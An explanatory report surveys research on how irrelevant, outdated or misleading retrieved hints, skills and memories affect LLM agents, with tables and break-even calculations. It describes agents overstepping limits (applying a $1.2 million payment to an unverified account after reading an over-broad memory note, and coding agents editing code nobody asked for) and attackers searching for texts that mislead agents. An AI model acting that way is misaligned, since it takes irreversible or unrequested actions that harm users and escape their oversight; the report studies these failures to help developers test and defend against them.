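A developer who can train the model can include unhelpful text in the training prompts. In *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) trained five open models to answer questions from a passage that was only sometimes useful. To get realistic distractors, the researchers took the top ten search results for each question and picked the one that shared the fewest words with the answer.

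Training only on useful passages made the models somewhat worse at ignoring distractors, because they learned to rely on whatever the prompt contained. When half the training passages were distractors, the models still used useful passages as well as before. On three of the five sets of questions, their results with a distractor came close to those with no passage. They remained more vulnerable on the other two sets, which are the most like an agent's work because they involve combining several facts or answering questions within a conversation.

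The paper concludes that a separate relevance check can be unnecessary. That may be true for short factual questions, which a model can answer from what it already knows. But an agent that follows a bad retrieved procedure has usually changed pages or files before it detects the mistake.

### Strong and weak distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how difficult the training distractors should be. Its benchmark, GSM-DC, generates school arithmetic problems from a diagram of quantities, in which arrows show how to calculate one quantity from others. It marks the path to the answer, then adds quantities off that path. In a two-step problem, light distraction means at most two extra quantities and hard distraction five or more.

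They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The table gives the percentage of new problems for which every step in the model's solution was correct:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
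| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

Training with hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained distractors, without lowering accuracy on problems that had none. Training with light distractors also helped on problems with distractors, but it lowered accuracy on those without them by almost 15 points and made the model worse on longer problems of both kinds. It is unclear why light distractors did so much harm, and a result from one very small model may not hold for larger ones. Still, the result suggests that nearly relevant text from an agent's own retriever is better training material than random text.

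Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to score partial solutions, so that the first model could try several next steps and keep the most promising. On the longer problems with distractors, this raised accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% for the model trained on hard distractors. An agent could use a similar method only where it can undo the steps it tries.

### Rewarding the model for finding the right source

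The training described so far has the model imitate correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that followed a distractor and reached the right answer by luck gets the same reward as one that found the right information.

The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds a second reward to the one for a correct answer. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the information it considers helpful into a marked section. A judge model compares this section with the passage that is actually helpful and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A correct answer therefore earns less if the model marked the wrong information.

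The table compares the methods on NoisyBench with look-alike text added, using ordinary averages of the eleven scores instead of the published harmonic means:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Prompting | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised training | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
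| Reward for the answer and the source (RARE) | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Supervised training on example answers badly hurt both Qwen models' performance, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting earlier abilities. Adding RARE to the answer reward raised every model's score by about 2 to 3 points. For the two smaller models, most of the total improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. The largest model improved by only 2.4 points. Its scores didn't improve on the two customer-service tests, which are the closest to an agent's work (21.9 to 21.3 for retail and 38.7 to 38.3 for airlines).

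The improvement for Qwen3-4B with random documents is about 25%, not the 55.4% the paper reports. The eleven scores in that row of the paper's table have a harmonic mean of about 44.6, but the paper gives it as 55.5.

Another limitation is that Lee and colleagues generated the look-alike distractors for training and testing in the same way. They removed overlapping samples, but a model may still have learned to recognise the distractors' style. A test with look-alike distractors from a real store would show whether the skill of ignoring distractors carries over.

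### Training hints into the model

A developer can also use hints only during training, so that the agent retrieves nothing when it is in use. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in four stages:

1. The agent attempted 1,200 training tasks in each environment without hints.
2. GPT-4o read the failed attempts and wrote short pieces of advice, such as opening a container before trying to put something in it.
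3. The agent attempted the tasks again with three of these hints in its prompt.
4. The researchers kept the successful attempts, deleted the hints from them, and trained the model on what remained.

The last step filters out much of the harm from bad hints, because if a hint misleads the agent into failing, that attempt isn't used for training. This may be why the smaller model did worse in the online shop with hints but better after training on the successful attempts.

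The table also includes ordinary training on the agent's own successes without hints:

| Method | Household tasks, 14B model | Shop, 14B model | Household tasks, 7B model | Shop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no hints | 79.9% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Hints in the prompt | 82.1% | 43.5% | 71.3% | 8.5% |
| Training on attempts without hints | 85.5% | 43.0% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Training on attempts with hints | 91.0% | 43.5% | 73.9% | 22.5% |

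On shopping tasks, training accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the hints add at most half a point. On household tasks, the hints add 6 to 11 points beyond ordinary training. The trained 14B model also used 17% fewer tokens on household tasks and 61% fewer on shopping tasks than the model with hints in its prompt. These results come from a single training run per setting.

An agent without a hint store can't retrieve a near miss. But a developer can delete an outdated skill from a store in seconds, whereas removing a learned habit requires retraining the model. Training therefore works better for advice that rarely changes, such as opening containers first, than for details that may change, such as the field names of an online service.

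### Supplying decisive evidence

If a misleading hint gets into the prompt, the model may still answer correctly if the prompt also contains text that establishes the right answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this with the model's own mistakes. They asked each model a difficult research question without any documents, kept its wrong answer, and put that answer back into the conversation before the model tried again. Models may treat a retrieved hint differently, because it comes from a store rather than from their own earlier answer.

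In the first experiment, the models couldn't search, and they were much better at rejecting a confidently stated wrong answer when the prompt contained passages with the right one. With those passages, the wrong answer lowered accuracy by at most 2 points for three of the four models and by 16.1 points for Nemotron-3-Nano. When the passages were on the topic but lacked the right answer, 82% of the models' definite answers repeated the wrong one.

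Two of the models then worked as search agents on about 25 questions each. Simply putting the right page at the top of the first search results had a limited effect, because the agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36 to 46% of runs. Putting the passage itself in the prompt worked much better. Compared with supplying a neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. These are the numbers of correct answers with the decisive passage:

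| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answer in the conversation | 23 of 25 | 12 of 26 |
| Wrong answer in the conversation | 21 of 25 | 9 of 26 |

Qwen3.5 nearly always recovered from the wrong answer. Nemotron usually didn't, but it also failed more than half the time when there was no wrong answer. In 19 of its 51 completed runs with the decisive passage, it searched until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned nothing. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. A rule for when to stop searching might therefore help Nemotron more than further evidence.

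This measure works only if the developer knows in advance which text is decisive. That is realistic for a tool's current documentation. Agents in the calendar experiment rarely looked up the documentation once they had earlier experience. If the developer adds it to the prompt whenever the agent uses the tool, the agent doesn't have to decide to check it.

### When agents ignore good hints

Strict thresholds, permission to ignore hints and training on distractors can all reduce an agent's use of good hints as well as unhelpful ones, and a test that measures only distraction would not show this.

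Mishra and Mishra counted how often agents use a correct memory. In the tasks with corrected facts, retrieval put the latest value in gpt-4.1-mini's prompt in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. The failure rate is at most 45%, because the automatic count missed some cases where the agent had used the value in a different format.

The 45% also combines two kinds of failure. The old value was often in the prompt too, and this outdated hint sometimes distracted the agent into choosing it. At other times, the agent asked the user or used a value between the old and new ones. Showing the date of each record might reduce both, though the study didn't test this.

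Declining to act on a memory can be sensible. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the refund amounts it remembered but refused to pay them without a supervisor's approval, and these runs counted as failures. It pointed out that the only evidence for the changes was its own earlier messages confirming what the user had said.

The clearest evidence that agents overlook good hints comes from Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They gave agents the skills needed for each task in SkillsBench and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The agents saw only names and descriptions at first and had to open a skill to read it:

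| Irrelevant skills | Runs that opened no skill | Share of the needed skills opened | Skills opened per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 73.5% | 1.72 |
| 10 | 13.0% | 67.8% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 27.9% | 52.9% | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 50.8% | 27.6% | 0.66 |

Even with 1,000 irrelevant skills available, the agents opened a wrong one in only about 7% of runs. By that measure they resisted distraction well, but half the time they worked without any skill.

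Task success fell less than the use of skills did. With only the needed skills, the three main models solved an average of 51.6% of tasks in at least one of three runs. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills lowered that average to 38.6%. With no skills it was 29.2%, so the benefit of having skills fell from 22.4 percentage points to 9.4.

The models could still recognise most of the needed skills, finding 73.9% of them when their only job was to pick skills from the full list. To test whether the list's length was the problem, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant names, descriptions and locations in ten tasks with placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so most of the problem came from the content of the irrelevant entries.

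Instructing the agents to consider skills before starting raised the share on these ten tasks to only 44.6%. In one run, an agent planned to load three skills by name, opened one of them, and failed.

Selecting skills in a separate step before the task worked better. With 1,000 irrelevant skills present, having a model first choose at most five skills restored average success to 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. It also reduced the tokens per run from about 1.97 million to 547,000. The selection took a median of 19 seconds, and the agent never received about a quarter of the skills it needed. Like the checks at the start of this section, this step tests whether a hint matches the task, and here it helped the agent use good hints as well as avoid bad ones.

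The problem can be hard to see in a stronger model's success rate. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the needed skills when no others were available and 30.9% when there were 1,000 others, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

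## Deciding whether an agent is reliable enough

After testing an agent and reducing the harm from irrelevant context, a developer still has to decide which tasks, if any, should use retrieval. That depends on how often the store contains something useful and how serious the consequences are when retrieval makes a task fail. The overall success rate doesn't measure either of these.

### Three scores for retrieval robustness

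Bloomberg researchers and their colleagues designed three scores to measure how well models cope with ordinary search results. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 1,500 questions, each with 5 to 100 passages from Wikipedia in three different orders. The scores are:

- **No-degradation rate:** the share of results with retrieval that are at least as good as the result for the same question without it.
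- **Retrieval size robustness:** the share of results that are at least as good as the results for the same question with every smaller number of passages.
- **Retrieval order robustness:** 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the results across different orders of the same passages, averaged over all questions and numbers of passages.

Here is an invented test with four questions, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

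| Question | No passages | 5 passages | 5, reversed | 10 passages | 10, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Three of the 16 results with retrieval are worse than the same question's result without it, all for question B, so the no-degradation rate is 13/16, or 81%. Of the eight results with ten passages, only the one for B in the original order is worse than the matching result with five, so size robustness is 7/8, or 88%. With two orders, the order score is 1 if the results agree and 0 if they differ. They differ only for B and C with five passages, so order robustness is 6/8, or 75%.

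Only the no-degradation rate counts the individual questions on which the agent does worse with retrieval than without it. Size robustness counts losses compared with retrieving fewer passages, and order robustness counts differences between passage orders, whether better or worse. If retrieval had changed the answer to question B from right to wrong in all four columns, B would still have scored as perfectly robust on the other two measures.

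All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. But the no-degradation rate overstates the reliability of a model that fails often, because a question it already gets wrong can't get worse. In the invented test, only A and B could get worse, and they did in 3 of 8 results. In EconSkills, a more extreme case, the agent initially solved only 35 of the 210 tasks that had no fitting skill. By the reconstructed count, it failed 18 of those 35 when given the optional hint, but the no-degradation rate is still 91% because it is calculated over all 210 tasks.

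This also explains why some larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the study. Cao and colleagues point out that these larger models answered more questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval could make more of their correct answers wrong. Mistral-Large did worse with retrieval on about 14% of all questions. It scored higher than o3-mini without passages, but with them it scored lower than both o3-mini and its own result without passages.

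Run-to-run variation also lowers the no-degradation rate. If 10% to 25% of task outcomes flip between runs, a second baseline run would score about 88% to 95%, so a developer should compare the agent's score with that of a baseline rerun rather than with 100%.

### When retrieval pays overall

Let m be the share of tasks for which the store has a fitting hint, g the average gain in success on those tasks, and l the average loss on the others. Then

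net effect = m × g − (1 − m) × l

and retrieval raises the overall success rate if

m > l / (g + l)

These are the break-even points from the EconSkills results:

| Added text | Gain with a fitting skill | Loss without one | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optional hint | 3 of 150 tasks (2.0 points) | 11 of 210 tasks (5.2 points) | 72% |
| Five retrieved skills | 6 of 150 tasks (4.0 points) | 5 of 210 tasks (2.4 points) | 37% |

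The library had a suitable skill for 42% of the tasks. By these figures, retrieving five skills was barely worthwhile, and providing the single hint was not.

The figures are far too uncertain to use as a rule. If the first group had one fewer net success and the second had one more net loss, the break-even share for five skills would be 46%, above 42%, so retrieval would no longer help.

The optional hint's gain is even less certain, since the reconstructed counts give a 95% interval of about −5 to +9 points. If the loss is 5.2 points, a gain of 9 points would put the break-even share at 37%. With no gain, as on the 100 new tasks, the hint could not raise overall success at any share.

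A developer therefore has to estimate all three numbers for their own agent. To estimate m, they can take a random sample of real tasks and have someone check, for each task, whether the store holds a hint that fits. They can't use a benchmark's share instead, because it depends on how the researchers built the library. Quan and Liu warn that their label means only that no skill came from the same family of tasks, so some of the 210 tasks may have had a useful skill anyway.

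The loss depends on which bad hints the retriever returns. In *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026), memories from a different task on the same website changed the success rate by at most 3 points. Memories that gave plausible but wrong advice for the task, shown at every step, lowered it by 14.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 20.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. These drops overstate the usual harm, because the researchers wrote the advice to mislead and picked 77 tasks whose outcome had already changed when they gave a Qwen model a memory. Still, a store with many plausible but wrong hints needs a much higher share of hints that fit the task to offset the harm.

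### How often agents meet distracting text in use

A test shows how much harm a bad hint does when it appears, but the total harm also depends on how often bad hints appear. Google has measured this frequency for a related distraction. Programmers often leave TODO or FIXME comments in code that cite a bug report by number, and many of these comments remain long after the bug is fixed.

In *Agent Distraction*, Saccone and Garikapati (2026) analyzed millions of sessions in which Google's coding agents read files. In 13% of these sessions, the agent came across at least one such comment. It acted on the comment in 6% of encounters and ignored it in the rest. In 83% of the sessions where it acted, the developer hadn't asked for work on that bug.

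Of these unrequested detours, 41% concerned bug reports that were already closed and 57% concerned open ones. In 39% of the detours about open reports, the agent edited code as well as looking up the bug.

Sessions with an unrequested detour took 70% more steps, 77% more tokens and 105% more waiting time. These figures come from a regression that controls for the developer, the type of task, the complexity of the code, the number of files read and several other factors. The effect of a detour could still be smaller, since a difficult task may lead an agent both to work longer and to look into more side issues. The study doesn't report success rates, so it doesn't show whether detours made tasks more likely to fail.

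Multiplying the percentages (13% × 6% × 83%) suggests that roughly one session in 150 had an unrequested detour. This is approximate because some of the percentages are of sessions and others are of encounters. At that rate, the detours would add about 0.5% to total token use. Most companies would barely notice that increase, but a developer would notice waiting twice as long for a result.

A developer with a hint store can make the same calculation from their own logs by counting how often the retriever returns a hint that doesn't fit and how often the agent acts on it. The counts can also show where cleaning up is worthwhile. Google used agents to find and delete thousands of obsolete comments over six months, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the changes.

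### When some tasks matter more

The break-even formula gives every task equal weight. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the severity of failures as a separate part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of why this matters for stored text. In the study, agents did 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to check. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

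The researchers put these notes in the prompt for simulated tasks with much higher stakes. A judge model rated the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 for stakes, and the new tasks at 9. In 200 of the new tasks, looking at the situation revealed a good reason to ask the user before going ahead. The table shows how often agents acted without asking, including when the prompt held the full record of the chore instead of the note:

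| Model | No memory | Record of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In one task, the user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without a memory, the agent questioned the account in all ten runs. When given a memory note from a task that involved deleting some benchmark results, it applied the configuration in all ten, even though its instructions were to be careful with irreversible actions.

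Part of the problem is that the notes were broader than the user's words. When the user said "No need to check with me" about one deletion, the note recorded a general preference for no confirmation. But reading the notes wouldn't be enough to find the dangerous ones, because notes that a judge model rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest.

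Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, was far more resistant than the others, though its rate still rose about sixfold. The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because Liang and colleagues designed every task to fall outside the note's scope and loaded the note automatically, whereas a retriever might not have returned it.

An average success rate can hide such a failure. Suppose an agent handles 990 routine tasks and 10 high-stakes ones. A note with an instruction to skip confirmation raises success from 80% to 81% on the routine tasks and lowers it from 99% to 34% on the high-stakes ones. The agent gains 9.9 successes and loses 6.5, so its overall success rate rises slightly. If a routine failure costs $10 and a high-stakes failure costs $100,000, the note saves $99 on routine tasks but adds $650,000 in losses on high-stakes ones.

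A developer can account for this by multiplying each task's change in failure probability by the harm a failure would cause, then adding up the results. If nobody can estimate the harm, the developer can at least set a separate failure limit for high-stakes tasks. A non-inferiority margin for the average doesn't protect high-stakes tasks, because a 3-point margin over these 1,000 tasks would allow 30 more failures, which could include all ten high-stakes tasks.

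Ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If an agent makes no unsafe choice in 10 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. If that many runs aren't practical, it is safer to have ordinary software require a person's approval for irreversible actions, whatever the agent's memory contains.

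### Other noise in the agent's surroundings

An agent that copes with bad hints may still fail when a user is unclear or a tool breaks. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested 24 models on customer service, deliveries, shopping and questions that require several searches. It added five kinds of noise to users' messages, such as contradictions and changes of topic, and five to the tools' outputs, such as missing data, false data and error messages. It kept every task solvable and ran each one four times.

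Noise lowered average success by 20.8% relative to clean conditions. Noise from tools did more harm than noise from users, and noise in the middle of a run generally did more harm than noise at the start or end. Models that reason before answering were generally no more robust than those that don't.

The 20.8% drop includes the effects of several kinds of noise that remove or falsify information the agent needs, so it isn't an estimate of the harm from irrelevant text. Failed tool calls did the most damage. The researchers also tuned the noise-generating program to hurt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible, so the drop is probably larger than ordinary noise would cause.

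The condition closest to irrelevant text is redundant tool output, such as a flight booking padded with timestamps and log numbers. In the retail tasks, it lowered average success from 72.0% to 64.8% across the 16 models with detailed results. In the in-store tasks, the published scores with redundant output match the clean scores to one decimal place for all 16 models. Separate runs would almost never match this closely, so the detailed figures deserve less trust than the overall finding.

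### Text written to mislead

An agent that ignores accidental irrelevant text may still be misled by text written to mislead it. Cao and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their scores. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, recommends testing both resistance to attack and stability under noisy retrieval.

An attacker can search for a text that misleads the agent, including one that a test on random texts would miss. Suppose an agent follows one misleading text in 1,000. A test with 300 random misleading texts would find no problem about 74% of the time. An attacker who tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The attacker can also write the text so that the retriever ranks it first.

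Passing a test against attacks doesn't show that an agent is safe from accidents either. The agent itself wrote the notes in the payment example after an ordinary request, so a filter for malicious content would not have flagged them.

### What a test report should contain

- The model version, tools, step limit and instructions, and the dates of the runs.
- Where the hints came from, how the tester picked them, and an example of each kind.
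- Success rates for unrelated, near-miss, outdated and fitting hints, next to the baseline.
- Gains and losses for each kind of hint, and the gains and losses from rerunning the baseline.
- The number of tasks and runs, the confidence intervals, and any margin the tester set beforehand.
- The tokens, steps and time per task.
- Separate results for high-stakes tasks, including actions the agent took without a required check.
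- The share of real tasks for which the store has a fitting hint, and how the tester estimated it.
- Whether the test included text written to mislead the agent.
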